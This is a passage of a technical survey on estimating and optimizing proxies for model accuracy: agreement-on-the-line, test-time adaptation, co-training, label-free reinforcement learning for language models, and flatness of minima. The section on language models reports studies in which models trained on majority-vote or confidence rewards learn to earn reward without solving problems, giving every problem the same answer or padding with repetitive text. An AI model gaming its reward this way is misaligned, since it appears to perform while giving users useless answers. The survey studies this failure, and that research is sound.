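Agreement-on-the-line, the pattern that Baek and colleagues found, can give good estimates even when errors aren't independent. Their plots use the probit scale, Φ⁻¹, which turns a percentage into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve: 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. The basic method has three steps:

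1. Measure each model's accuracy on labelled source images, and the agreement of each pair of models on both source and target images.
2. Fit the line Φ⁻¹(target agreement) = a × Φ⁻¹(source agreement) + b.
3. Put each model's source accuracy into the same equation in place of source agreement. The result is its estimated target accuracy.

For CIFAR-10 images with artificial fog, the fitted slope was 0.870 and the intercept was −0.239. A model with 95% source accuracy has a probit value of 1.645, so its estimated probit value on the foggy images is 0.870 × 1.645 − 0.239 = 1.19, which corresponds to 88.3% accuracy. The line fitted to the true accuracies gives 87.4%.

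A refined version also uses the target agreement of each pair directly. On the probit scale, it estimates the pair's average target accuracy as

target agreement + a × (average source accuracy − source agreement).

The bracketed term corrects for shared mistakes. The method uses source labels to measure the gap between agreement and accuracy, then assumes that the same gap, multiplied by the slope, applies to the target domain.

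The table compares this version's average error, in percentage points, with that of two simpler estimates.

| Target data | Refined line method | Confidence threshold | Agreement taken as accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 (dataset collected anew) | 1.11 | 1.21 | 5.98 |
| ImageNet-V2 (dataset collected anew) | 2.06 | 1.14 | 6.70 |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 1.30 | 1.53 | 8.99 |
| RxRx1 (cell images from new batches) | 0.27 | 2.97 | 8.69 |
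| Camelyon17 (new hospital) | 5.47 | 11.93 | 6.79 |
| iWildCam (new wildlife cameras) | 4.95 | 12.12 | 7.35 |

The line method is least accurate on the last two datasets, where neither accuracy nor agreement follows a straight line. Baek and colleagues recommend first checking whether the agreement points fall on a line, a check that requires no target labels. The accuracy and agreement lines seem to match only for neural networks. For other models, such as random forests, the slopes differed.

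This check is useful but can't guarantee a good estimate, since the impossibility results described earlier apply to agreement too. Han and colleagues point out that their result does not rule out label-free guarantees when a further assumption links the two domains, such as a limit on how much more common any combination of input and label can become. Agreement-on-the-line also links the domains, but it is supported by experiments, not by a proof.

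### When models learn the same shortcut

A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but isn't reliable elsewhere. Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023) studied cases such as cats appearing mostly indoors and dogs mostly outdoors in *Accuracy on the Curve*. For each dataset, they trained 500 models on a mix of about 90% typical and 10% atypical images, then tested them on an even mix.

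Two classifiers that looked only at the background would agree on every image in both domains, even though their accuracy would fall from 90% on the source mix to 50% on the target mix. Real models rely on the background to varying degrees, but they still tend to misclassify the same indoor dogs. Liang and colleagues found that agreement was systematically higher than accuracy on the three datasets with spurious correlations, so accuracy estimates based on agreement were too high. On three datasets without spurious correlations, agreement and accuracy matched almost perfectly.

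Target accuracy also followed a curve instead of a line when Liang and colleagues plotted it against source accuracy. To test the cause, they fixed the number of training images at 10,000 and strengthened the spurious correlation step by step, and the curve became more pronounced each time. The usual probit transformation did not remove the curve on the datasets with spurious correlations. The agreement points also curved, so a developer who checks whether they form a straight line may notice the problem.

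### Test-time adaptation can make agreement more reliable

Optimizing one proxy can also make another more useful. In *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line*, Kim, Sun and colleagues (2023) adapted models to unlabelled target images with seven methods, including Tent, and measured accuracy and agreement on source and target images during adaptation. On Camelyon17, Tent raised the R² of the linear fit between source and target from 0.33 to 0.97 for accuracy and from 0.15 to 0.97 for agreement.

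Estimates usually improved as a result. On CIFAR-10-C with Gaussian noise, the average estimation error fell from 11.99 to 2.34 points, although the paper's results section gives the starting error as 10.76. The next table shows averages for the refined line method, with and without Tent.

| Target data | Model accuracy, unadapted | Model accuracy, Tent | Estimation error, unadapted | Estimation error, Tent |
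|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 68.6% | 84.6% | 5.87 | 0.77 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 41.0% | 58.9% | 7.22 | 0.88 |
| ImageNet-C | 19.6% | 43.4% | 5.95 | 4.57 |
| Camelyon17 | 65.9% | 85.6% | 13.46 | 2.27 |
| iWildCam | 49.7% | 52.6% | 2.82 | 2.96 |

Kim and colleagues explain the stronger accuracy trend with a simple model. Suppose two classes have Gaussian distributions with means μ and −μ and the same covariance matrix Σ. A linear classifier with weights θ then has accuracy Φ(θᵀμ/√(θᵀΣθ)). If the shift only multiplies the means by α and the covariance by γ², the number inside Φ is multiplied by α/γ for every classifier, so the accuracies, transformed by Φ⁻¹, fall on a line with slope α/γ. A shift that changes the direction of the means or the shape of the covariance can move classifiers off this line.

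Adaptation brought real networks closer to this simple case. On the noisy CIFAR-10 images, Tent raised the average cosine similarity between source and target class means from 0.69 to 0.99, and between covariances from 0.75 to 0.97, where 1 means identical directions. The theory covers only accuracy, so the matching agreement line has only been observed empirically.

The effect depends on the network and on what the method changes. It was less consistent in models without batch normalization layers, which Tent usually adjusts. For a method that adapts only the final layer, R² was 0.80 for accuracy and 0.46 for agreement.

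### Choosing settings for adapted models

Kim and colleagues also chose hyperparameters without target labels, but they selected the adapted model with the best accuracy on labelled source images, not the one with the highest agreement. This works if the models' source and target accuracies lie on a rising line. They used agreement to help determine whether such a line existed, and to estimate accuracy when comparing adaptation methods. On CIFAR-10-C, the selected Tent model was within one point of the best candidate for each hyperparameter they varied.

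The candidates almost certainly included collapsed models. On Camelyon17, the learning rate with the lowest entropy gave a model 48.4 points less accurate than the best one, so it was at most 52% accurate, which is about chance for two equally common classes. The table shows how many points the selected Tent model fell short of the best candidate.

| Target data | Setting varied | Entropy | Information maximization | Source accuracy |
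|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | learning rate | 8.9 | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| ImageNet-C | learning rate | 20.5 | 1.5 | 9.7 |
| ImageNet-C | batch size | 42.3 | 1.0 | 5.6 |
| Camelyon17 | learning rate | 48.4 | 46.4 | 1.1 |
| Camelyon17 | batch size | 46.7 | 46.7 | 1.4 |

Selecting models by source accuracy avoided the collapsed ones on Camelyon17, as it did in Cygert and colleagues' experiments with Tent. High agreement alone would not have ruled them out. Selecting by source accuracy led to the largest loss on ImageNet-C, because models adapted with very small learning rates didn't follow the line. These models had probably kept their source accuracy while hardly adapting to the target images.

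These results show that agreement can remain informative about accuracy while training lowers entropy. They don't test agreement as a training objective, because Tent adapts each model separately and doesn't reward two models for giving the same answer.

The line method also needs source data, which users of test-time adaptation may not have, though 5% of that data was enough for nearly the same precision. *AETTA* (2024) avoids this requirement by comparing an adapted model with copies of itself in which random parts of the network are switched off. The disagreement between them approximates the model's error only under assumptions about how independent the copies are and how well calibrated their confidence is.

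### Training classifiers to agree

The two deer-and-fox classifiers with independent errors disagree on 32 photographs, and exactly one is right about each. Training could remove all the disagreement in several ways. If both classifiers adopt the correct answer every time, they become 96% accurate. If one copies the other, both are 80% accurate, and if both adopt the wrong answer every time, they fall to 64%. Agreement is 100% in all three cases, so for training to improve accuracy, something other than the agreement objective must favour the correct answers.

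In co-regularization, labelled examples play that role, because the method minimizes error on labelled data together with disagreement on unlabelled data. Co-training increases agreement indirectly. Two classifiers start from the same small labelled set but use different features, such as the text of a web page and the text of links to it. Each then labels some new examples for the other, both retrain, and the process repeats.

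Wang and Zhou show that co-training needs disagreement at the start, because a classifier learns nothing from a partner that already gives the same answers. Their guarantee of improvement requires the initial disagreement to exceed one classifier's error rate plus half of the other's. If both error rates are 20%, the disagreement must exceed 30%. The pair with independent errors just meets this condition, disagreeing on 32% of examples, but the pair with ten shared mistakes disagrees on only 20%.

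Agreement and accuracy can rise together during this process. In Wang and Zhou's experiments on four datasets, disagreement generally fell or levelled off after the first few rounds, and error rates tended to do the same. In one run that began with twelve labelled web pages, disagreement rose at first. Wang and Zhou attribute this to each classifier learning more of the task from its own features.

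Wang and Zhou also argue that the classifiers eventually become so similar that disagreement approaches zero, while wrong labels passed between them can stop accuracy from improving. Further training may then make the classifiers worse. If disagreement reaches zero, agreement overstates accuracy by the remaining error rate. Wang and Zhou didn't test how well agreement estimates accuracy after training. The line method might not correct the overestimate, because if classifiers learn to agree mainly on target images, the gap between accuracy and agreement on source images no longer applies to the target domain.

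Models can also agree closely without being trained to agree. In *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026) study when models that predict numbers agree after separate training on samples from the same distribution. One result concerns stacking, which uses regression to combine the predictions of k models. The expected squared difference between the predictions of two independently built stacks is at most four times the reduction in mean squared error from doubling k. Two stacks therefore agree closely when doubling k would barely reduce the error, even if both are inaccurate.

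Training classifiers to disagree can make agreement a better estimate of accuracy. Chen and colleagues' 2021 method trains a group of "check" models and flags the images on which they mostly disagree with the evaluated model. It gives each flagged image a provisional label that differs from the evaluated model's answer, trains new check models with these labels, and repeats the process. The accuracy estimate is the share of images left unflagged. On iWildCam, one version reduced the estimation error by at least 70% compared with earlier methods. This works because the check models learn to disagree on suspected mistakes, where they would otherwise tend to repeat the evaluated model's errors. The check models must still give the right answer wherever the evaluated model does, or the method will flag correct predictions and underestimate accuracy.

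## Language models trained on their own confidence or majority vote

Developers can train a language model on maths problems without an answer key by rewarding it for confident solutions, or for solutions that reach the same answer as most of its other attempts. Accuracy usually rises at first, and in some experiments it rises as fast as it does with an answer key. But if training on a large set of problems continues for long, models often learn to earn the reward without solving the problems, and some end up giving every problem the same answer.

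### Reinforcement learning without an answer key

These methods are variants of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a standard way to improve a model's reasoning on problems with checkable answers. Each training step works as follows:

1. The model writes several solutions to each problem in a batch, typically between 8 and 32.
2. A program gives each solution a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the answer key and 0 if it doesn't.
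3. The training algorithm subtracts the average reward for that problem from each solution's reward. The result is the solution's advantage.
4. It updates the parameters so that solutions with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

The label-free versions change only the second step. The majority-vote reward is

r = 1 if the solution's final answer is the most frequent one among the samples, and 0 otherwise.

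Suppose four of eight solutions give the answer 12, three give 15 and one gives 9. Each solution gets a reward of 1 if it matches the most common answer and 0 otherwise. The average reward is 0.5, so the solutions that answer 12 have an advantage of +0.5 and the others −0.5. If the right answer is 15, the update makes the model less likely to give that answer.

Confidence rewards don't compare answers. They use the probabilities that the model assigns to tokens, the words and word fragments it writes one at a time. The token-level entropy reward is

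r = −(1/T) Σ H_t,

where T is the number of tokens in the solution and H_t is the entropy of the model's prediction for token t. This applies to text the same objective that Tent applies to images. Self-certainty is a similar reward that measures how far the predictions are from uniform. The probability reward multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in a solution, and "trajectory-level entropy" is the average of their logarithms.

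### The sharpening theorem

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) proves that under certain assumptions a majority-vote reward drives a model towards whichever answer it favoured at the start. The proof begins with a common training objective, the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence between the new model and the old one. A larger β means a larger penalty for moving away from the old model.

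For a single problem, let p be the probability that the old model gives the winning answer, and q the probability that the new one does. The vote depends only on the final answer, so training has no reason to change the relative probabilities of solutions that share an answer. The objective is then

q − β [q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))].

Setting its derivative with respect to q to zero gives

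ln(q/(1 − q)) = ln(p/(1 − p)) + 1/β.

Each round therefore multiplies the odds of the winning answer by e^(1/β), which is about 2.72 when β = 1. If the model gives a wrong answer with a probability of 40% and that answer wins the vote, its odds rise from 0.67 to 1.81 and its probability rises to 64%. The table shows the results if the same answer keeps winning and each round starts from the previous round's model.

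| Answer | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer that wins the vote | 40% | 64% | 83% | 93% |
| Right answer | 35% | 21% | 10% | 4% |
| All other answers | 25% | 15% | 7% | 3% |

In practice, each training step covers only part of the distance to the optimum. The theorem says that the winning answer's probability still converges to 100%, on two assumptions:

- **Majority stability.** The answer that wins the first vote also wins every later one.
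- **Effective learning.** Every update raises the winning answer's probability, and the updates do not become so small that progress stops.

To test the assumptions, He and colleagues trained a model separately on each of four problems, with 1,024 samples per vote. The winning answer to each problem never changed, and its probability rose from between 7% and 15% at the start to between 98.5% and 99.8% by step 50.

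The majority answer is less certain to stay the same with the eight samples that the same researchers use in normal training. In the example above, if all the other answers differ from one another, the right answer wins about 44% of first votes with eight samples, but only about 3% with 1,024. Luck in the early votes can therefore decide which answer the model settles on.

The result also depends on measuring the KL divergence from the previous round's model. If the penalty were always measured from the original model, the wrong answer's probability would stop rising at 64% with β = 1. With β = 0.1 the limit is 99.99%, so smaller values of β give little protection. The paper's main experiments used no penalty.

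He et al. extend the argument to several other rewards in a proof sketch. The probability reward, for example, is higher for solutions to which the model already assigns a higher probability, so training makes those solutions even more likely. Self-certainty does not necessarily rank solutions by their probability, but it also favours concentrated predictions.

The theorem explains why wrong answers can become entrenched, but it doesn't predict a fall in average accuracy. If the model converges to its first majority answer on every problem, its final accuracy is the share of problems on which that answer was right. This is usually higher than the accuracy of single attempts. For example, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, tested Qwen3-4B-Base on 134 hard competition problems. Single attempts were right 18.5% of the time, while the majority answer from 64 attempts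 was right on 50.3% of the problems. Training on those problems exactly as the theorem describes would raise accuracy to about 50% and keep it there, so the collapses seen in experiments need a further explanation.

### Rising rewards and falling accuracy

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small, 1.7-billion-parameter model, on DAPO-17k, which contains about 17,000 competition maths problems. They tested it on problems from three other competitions. Early in training, the majority-vote reward raised accuracy at least as much as the answer key did. Later, the majority-vote reward kept rising while test accuracy fell. Reward accuracy, or how often the vote gives the same reward as the answer key, also fell.

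They then varied the sampling temperature, the number of solutions per problem, the batch size for each update and the strength of the KL penalty. Nearly all settings eventually led to a decline. Even when they combined the most stable settings, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data. This is good evidence that tuning mostly delays the collapse in this model, though they could have missed a stable setting.

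The same thing happened with a larger model. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) used majority voting to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of problems. On two of them, with 12,000 and 919 problems, test accuracy matched that of training with an answer key. On the harder DAPO set, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about three quarters of the final level reached with the answer key. It then fell sharply, while the vote reward and the KL divergence from the original model jumped. The objective included a KL penalty with a coefficient of only 0.001. Longer training on the 12,000-problem set also led to collapse.

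After 1,200 steps on DAPO, the model wrote incoherent text and answered "1" to every problem. Always answering "1" earns the maximum reward because all the samples for a problem agree. Shafayat and colleagues point out that giving the same response to every question is an optimal solution to the objective.

### The same answer to unrelated questions

A collapsed model can keep reasoning sensibly and still give a useless final answer. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, trained Qwen2.5-3B on science problems with a majority-vote reward. Accuracy improved for a while and then collapsed after about 500 steps. They give two examples from step 846:

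- One problem concerned a sugar solution made with 100 grams of water. The model correctly worked out that it needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer.
- The other asked for the maximum speed of a wheel driven by a constant torque τ₀ against friction proportional to its speed, with friction constant k. The model derived the correct expression, τ₀/k, and again gave 0 as its final answer.

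Both solutions earned the full reward of 1, because all the sampled solutions agreed on 0.

The reasoning can survive because the vote counts only the final answers. Changing the few tokens of each answer is enough to make all the samples agree, so training puts little pressure on the text before them to change. But the reward also doesn't fall if the reasoning deteriorates for some other reason, which may be why the text became incoherent in the experiment by Shafayat and colleagues.

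These collapses differ from the process in the sharpening theorem. The majority answer to the sucrose problem was presumably not 0 at first, so it must have changed during training, contrary to the theorem's majority-stability assumption. The theorem also treats each problem separately, but all problems share the model's parameters. A model that learns to end every solution with 0 can therefore raise its reward on thousands of problems at once, much as a shared bias lets an image classifier lower its entropy by labeling every animal a deer.

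### How five rewards fail

He et al. trained the same 1.7-billion-parameter model with five label-free rewards, tuning the settings separately for each. Accuracy declined most slowly with majority vote and self-certainty, and neither caused a collapse within one pass through the data. The other three rewards failed in ways that follow from their formulas.

The probability reward led to very short answers. The reward is the product of the token probabilities, so each additional token lowers it. A solution of 200 tokens with a probability of 0.99 each has a probability of 0.13, while one of 20 tokens with a probability of 0.95 each has 0.36. The shorter solution gets a higher reward even though the model is less certain of each token. He and colleagues suggest that averaging over the length would probably reduce this bias.

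The two entropy rewards do average over length, and they led to repetition. Once a model has repeated a phrase several times, it can predict the next repetition with near certainty. Suppose a solution has 100 tokens with an average entropy of 0.5. Adding 900 repetitive tokens with an entropy of 0.01 reduces the average to 0.059, which improves the reward without changing the solution.

Self-certainty did much worse in a study by Rahman and colleagues, where it led to collapse in every combination of model and subject tested. The models and training problems differed from those in the experiment by He and colleagues, so the slow decline in that experiment may not carry over to other settings.

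### Why small sets of problems are safer

He et al. also trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, using the trajectory-level entropy reward. In 22 cases, the model only became more confident in its initial answer, whether right or wrong. In the other three, the answer changed, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong. The outcome depended largely on whether the solution with the highest reward was usually correct.

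Training on one problem also affected others. The researchers chose six problems on which the highest-reward solution was mostly wrong, and trained the model on each one separately. The model became more confident in its errors on those problems, but its answers to two problems it hadn't trained on changed from wrong to right. A theory that treats each problem separately can't explain this.

In 600-step runs with majority voting, training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems and collapsed with 512 or more. The results for 32 and 512 problems held in three repetitions with different random seeds. The KL divergence from the original model was about twice as large after training on 512 problems as after training on 32.

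He et al. suggest that a model trained on few problems learns isolated facts about them without changing its general behaviour. Shafayat et al. offer a complementary explanation. With few problems, the model soon gives each one the same answer every time. All its solutions to a problem then earn the same reward, so every advantage is zero and training has no further effect. With a large set, the model keeps meeting problems on which its solutions disagree, so training keeps pushing it towards an answer that earns reward on all of them.

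Small training sets are common in test-time training, where developers train a model on the questions they want it to answer. When He and colleagues did this with 40 competition problems, accuracy rose and stayed stable. Accuracy also improved on problems from a different competition.

Training helped even when nearly all the votes were wrong. In one experiment, the training set was 32 problems on which the model usually agreed on a wrong answer. After the first 100 steps, no vote matched the answer key, but accuracy on two other sets of problems rose. The model can't have learned correct answers from these votes, so it must have learned something else, such as how to present an answer. Wilson and colleagues note that Qwen models can improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness, so gains in these models are weak evidence that the votes were informative.

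### Which models collapse

The starting model strongly affects how long training stays useful. On DAPO-17k, He et al. found that reward accuracy for Qwen2.5-1.5B fell almost to zero by step 200, while a related model already fine-tuned on written-out reasoning stayed above 80%. Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40, but a fine-tuned version improved for a while before collapsing.

Rahman and colleagues compared Qwen and Llama models on maths, science and graph problems. When trained on their own majority votes, only a Qwen model specialized in maths kept its gains. Even when trained with an answer key, the Llama models often reached correct answers through reasoning that didn't support those answers. Fine-tuning a Llama model on worked solutions before reinforcement learning let it improve under majority voting, and further pre-training on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text increased the gains.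 Fine-tuning on the same problems without the reasoning did not help.

He et al. used the differences between models as a diagnostic test. They trained seven models by majority vote and recorded the step at which each model collapsed, meaning its reward accuracy fell below 1%. This took between 14 and 195 steps. Models that collapsed later also tended to gain more from training with an answer key. The test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than full training. Measuring reward accuracy requires the correct answers, although the paper describes the test as needing no labels.

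### Checking answers with an external program

Some problems are hard to solve but easy to check. In the Countdown task, a model must combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 22 from 3, 5 and 7 with 3 × 5 + 7. A short program can check any proposed expression without an answer key. A program can also run code against tests, and a proof checker such as Lean can verify a formal proof.

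These checks don't depend on the model's confidence or on agreement between its answers, so the model can't earn a reward by repeating one answer. He and colleagues argue that this makes external rewards a better basis for long training. An inadequate check can still reward wrong answers, such as incorrect code that passes an incomplete set of tests.

Their own experiment gives less direct evidence. They trained two small Qwen3 models on 4,000 Countdown problems, but the reward came from the model's judgements of its own solutions, made in response to a separate prompt. They used a program that evaluated the expressions only for comparison and to measure accuracy. Self-checking led to higher accuracy than the entropy reward. Around step 200, the model's judgements became less accurate as training began to exploit them, but their accuracy then recovered while true performance kept rising.

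Self-checking also depended on how well the model followed instructions. The 1.7-billion-parameter base model improved with only one of the two checking prompts tested. An instruction-tuned version started above 60% accuracy and passed 80% with both prompts. The experiment shows that a model can usefully check its own arithmetic, but its judgement, unlike a program's, can still change during training.

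### Why wrong votes can cancel out

For a time, majority voting can train a model almost as well as an answer key, even when many votes are wrong. Wilson and colleagues explain this by looking at whole batches. Each training step adds up the gradients from all the problems in a batch and updates the shared parameters once. With batches of 64 to 128 problems, a problem's own gradient caused only 0.09% to 0.38% of the change in a Qwen3 model's output on that problem, and the other problems caused nearly all of it.

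A wrong vote does little harm on its own, but wrong votes can add up if they all push the model in the same direction. Suppose training on an answer key would move the model one unit per problem in a shared, useful direction, and each wrong vote adds an error of five units. In a batch of 256 problems with 77 wrong votes, the useful movement is 256 units. The errors add up to only about 5 × √77 ≈ 44 units if they point in unrelated directions, because they mostly cancel, but to 5 × 77 = 385 units if they all point the same way.

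Wilson and colleagues define misdirection as the sideways part of the majority-vote update, relative to the size of the answer-key update. For large batches it approaches

ε (s_e/s_g) √(ρ_e/ρ_g).

Here ε is the share of wrong votes, s_e and s_g are the typical sizes of the errors and the answer-key gradients, and ρ_e and ρ_g measure how closely the errors and the gradients, respectively, align from one problem to another. If the errors don't align at all, ρ_e is zero and the misdirection disappears, however many votes are wrong, but a larger batch can't remove the misdirection caused by errors that do align.

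They tested this on five Qwen and Llama models before training. For all five, the expected majority-vote update pointed in the same direction as the answer-key update, within the margin of error. The table compares several rewards on the same solutions from Qwen3-1.7B-Base. A cosine of 1 means that a reward's update points in the same direction as the answer-key update, though sampling error can push the estimate slightly above 1.

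| Reward | Solutions with the wrong reward | Cosine with the answer-key update |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key with random errors | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| Answer key with errors that depend on solution length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Self-certainty | – | 0.90 |
| Solution length | – | −0.42 |

The first two rewards contain the same number of errors, but the errors that depend on length always favour the same kind of solution, so they don't cancel out. Self-certainty has a milder form of this flaw, because it favours confident solutions on every problem.

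An experiment by Rahman and colleagues supports the idea that errors specific to single problems do limited harm. They replaced the correct answers to some training problems with the model's most frequent wrong answer. Qwen models kept their gains in maths and science with up to 70% of the answers replaced. Llama models did worse in those subjects once half the answers were wrong, as did a Qwen model on graph problems, so this tolerance also depends on the model.

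Majority voting can match an answer key in this way only if the model's mistakes differ from problem to problem and the batch is large enough for them to cancel. On the three models measured, the shared signal became larger than the problem-specific part once the batch reached 37 to 66 problems. Wilson and colleagues expect majority voting to fail on widely held misconceptions, where the same error affects many problems.

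They also trained Qwen3-4B-Base with batches of 256 problems. After 20 steps, its majority answer was right on 13 of the 66 hard test problems where it had been wrong, about three times the rate expected from resampling alone. None of these problems was deliberately included in the training set, so most of the improvement must have come from learning on other problems.

On 500 test problems, however, majority-vote training raised the accuracy of the majority answer from 74.7% to only 77.2%, while training with the answer key raised it to 84.5%. Errors from successive training steps also shared a small common component, so they accumulated slightly faster than random errors would.

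### Where the two accounts conflict

In both accounts, a wrong majority answer earns a reward. Under the sharpening theorem, this makes the model more likely to give the wrong answer to that problem. But Wilson and colleagues found that the effect of the whole batch usually outweighs this. In the first training batch, the majority-vote update increased the expected true reward on 82% of the 76 problems with a wrong majority.

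Batch size explains much of this difference. He et al. tested the theorem by training on one problem at a time, so no other problems could outweigh a wrong majority vote. They also found that training on one problem can correct the model's answer to another, which fits the batch-size explanation better than it fits their theorem.

Training length also matters. Wilson and colleagues analysed only the first 20 steps in detail, while many of the collapses appeared after hundreds. A model that learns to answer 0 to everything makes the same error on all problems, and their theory predicts failure when errors are shared in this way. Errors might therefore cancel early in training and align later. Neither group measured how closely errors aligned while a model was collapsing, so this is a conjecture.

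The accounts conflict more directly on the effect of repeating problems. Wilson and colleagues expect errors to accumulate when a model sees the same problems repeatedly, and recommend a fresh and varied supply. But in experiments by He and colleagues, training stayed stable when a model saw the same 32 problems 600 times, and collapsed on larger sets. A possible reason is that small sets stop producing a training signal once the model's answers are unanimous, before enough errors accumulate to cause a collapse.

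Studies also disagree about whether votes should come from the current model or from a frozen copy of the original. Wilson and colleagues found that at step 20, votes from the frozen copy were nearly as accurate, but the update from those votes moved the model 63% as far in the answer-key direction as the answer key would, compared with 98% for current votes. Shafayat and colleagues, who trained for much longer, found that frozen votes gave similar accuracy and kept training stable. A model can't change frozen votes by changing its own answers, so answering "1" to everything earns a reward only on problems where the original model voted for 1.

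## Flatness as a measure and as a target

Training methods that seek flat minima often make models more accurate, but it is unclear whether flatness itself causes the improvement. Flatness predicts accuracy mainly among models trained in similar ways. In a varied pool, the flattest models are often among the less accurate ones, and there is little evidence that choosing the flattest model works well for a new domain.

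### Why flat minima were expected to generalize

One argument for flat minima is that the loss on new data forms a surface much like the training loss but slightly displaced, and this displacement raises the loss less at a flat minimum than at a sharp one. Suppose the training loss for one parameter w is aw² and the loss on new data is a(w − 0.1)². Training finds w = 0, where the loss on new data is 0.01a. That is 0.01 at a flat minimum with a = 1, but 1 at a sharp minimum with a = 100. A distribution shift displaces the surface further, so it should make flatness matter even more.

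The other argument is that flatter minima correspond to simpler models. If the loss barely changes around a minimum, the parameters can be rounded without much harm, so it takes fewer digits to describe the model. Simpler models tend to overfit less. Early experiments seemed to support this, since the minima that generalized well were usually flatter than those that didn't.

### Changing the score without changing the function

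Most flatness scores are flawed because they depend on how a network is parameterized. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh et al. (2017) showed that two networks can make identical predictions but differ greatly in flatness.

The smallest example is a network with two parameters that predicts w₁w₂x. With one training example, where both the input and the correct output are 1, the loss is

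L = (w₁w₂ − 1)².

The loss is zero wherever w₁w₂ = 1. A common measure of sharpness is the trace of the Hessian, the sum of the second derivatives of the loss with respect to each parameter. At these minima, the trace equals 2w₁² + 2w₂².

| Parameters (w₁, w₂) | Prediction for input x | Hessian trace | Largest rise in loss within a distance of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | x | 4 | 0.02 |
| (10, 0.1) | x | 200 | 1.0 |

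The second network looks about fifty times sharper by either measure, but it makes the same predictions. Larger networks with rectified linear units, which replace negative values with zero, allow the same change. Multiplying one layer's weights by a positive number and dividing the next layer's weights by the same number leaves every output the same. Dinh and colleagues proved that almost any minimum of such a network has an equivalent one with arbitrarily high curvature. They also considered a definition of flatness based on the volume of the region where the loss stays nearly constant. Every minimum is infinitely flat by that definition, so it can't be used to rank models.

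This is a case of causal Goodhart. But the proof doesn't show that ordinary training produces such lopsided weights, so flatness could still correlate with accuracy among models trained in practice.

Adaptive sharpness removes the problem by changing each parameter in proportion to its size. In the example, this means multiplying each second derivative by the square of its parameter, which gives 2w₂²w₁² + 2w₁²w₂² = 4 at both points. However, once a classifier gets every training image right, multiplying its logits by a large constant drives both the loss and the adaptive sharpness towards zero. As with entropy, a model can therefore score well just because it is very confident. One remedy is to divide each image's logits by their standard deviation before computing the sharpness.

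### Does flatness predict accuracy?

*A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) tested adaptive sharpness on several pools of trained models, with and without this correction. If flatter models generalize better, sharpness and test error should have a positive rank correlation.

They found no such pattern among 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, where the correlation was close to zero or negative. Among CLIP and 71 versions of it that other researchers had fine-tuned on ImageNet with random hyperparameters, the flatter models consistently did worse on three shifted datasets of drawings, sketches and deliberately difficult photographs. They also tested 50 language models that differed only in their random seed, taken from a larger collection whose accuracy on one set of unusual sentences ranged from 5% to 55%.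 Among the 50, the correlation between sharpness and error on those sentences never exceeded 0.04.

The learning rate explains part of this. Higher learning rates tend to lead to flatter minima. They can help a network trained from scratch, but in fine-tuning they also overwrite the features that CLIP learned from a much larger dataset and that make it robust to distribution shift. Sharpness therefore varies with the learning rate, whose effect on accuracy differs between the two cases. This may also be why Nakai and colleagues found that, for one architecture, many scores ranked runs with different learning rates about as well as chance.

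Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 small convolutional networks (ResNet-18s) on CIFAR-10. Among networks trained with the same image augmentation, flatter ones clearly had lower test error. Across all 200, however, the correlation between sharpness and test error was 0.30 with one version of the sharpness measure and −0.36 with another. For transformers trained on the same images, one version gave a correlation of −0.68, meaning that sharper networks tended to have lower test error.

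They also argue that no single definition of sharpness can work for all data. For example, two linear models with weights (3, 0, 0) and (1.5, 1.5, 1.5) might fit the training data equally well. In the kind of network they analysed, a suitably scaled average-case sharpness equals the sum of the absolute weights, which is 3 for the first model and 4.5 for the second. Worst-case sharpness equals the largest weight, which is 3 for the first and 1.5 for the second. The two definitions therefore disagree about which model is flatter. Which model generalizes better depends on whether the true relationship involves few inputs or many.

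*A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) compares networks trained from the same ten sets of initial weights, with the images in the same order, changing only the regularization (measures meant to reduce overfitting). The table shows the results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. SAM is a training method designed to find flat minima. Rescaling the layers doesn't affect "relative flatness", and despite the name, higher values mean a sharper minimum.

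| Training | Test accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images | Relative flatness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regularization | 72.0% | 58.6% | 35 |
| Weight decay | 72.1% | 58.6% | 60 |
| SAM | 79.4% | 66.3% | 75 |
| Weight decay and SAM | 80.2% | 67.1% | 89 |
| Altered images | 88.6% | 68.8% | 2,903 |
| Altered images and SAM | 90.8% | 71.4% | 4,971 |

The ranking from flattest to sharpest is also the ranking from least to most accurate. On CIFAR-100, however, weight decay made the minimum sharper and lowered accuracy from 53.0% to 52.1%, so a sharper minimum doesn't always come with higher accuracy.

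Mason-Williams and colleagues suggest that sharpness reflects the complexity of the function a network has learned. To test this, they trained small networks to separate points on two circles, one inside the other. As they moved the circles closer together, the minima became sharper, although every network still classified every test point correctly. Training on random labels also produced sharp minima, but accuracy was poor. A sharp minimum can therefore mean either that a network has memorized noise or that it has learned a fine distinction.

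The networks' confidence in their predictions may explain some of the pattern in the table. The network without regularization fitted its training images perfectly with a loss of about 0.0001, and relative flatness shrinks as predictions on those images approach certainty. Mason-Williams and colleagues did not apply the logit correction that Andriushchenko and colleagues used. They also say their experiments do not resolve the causal relationship.

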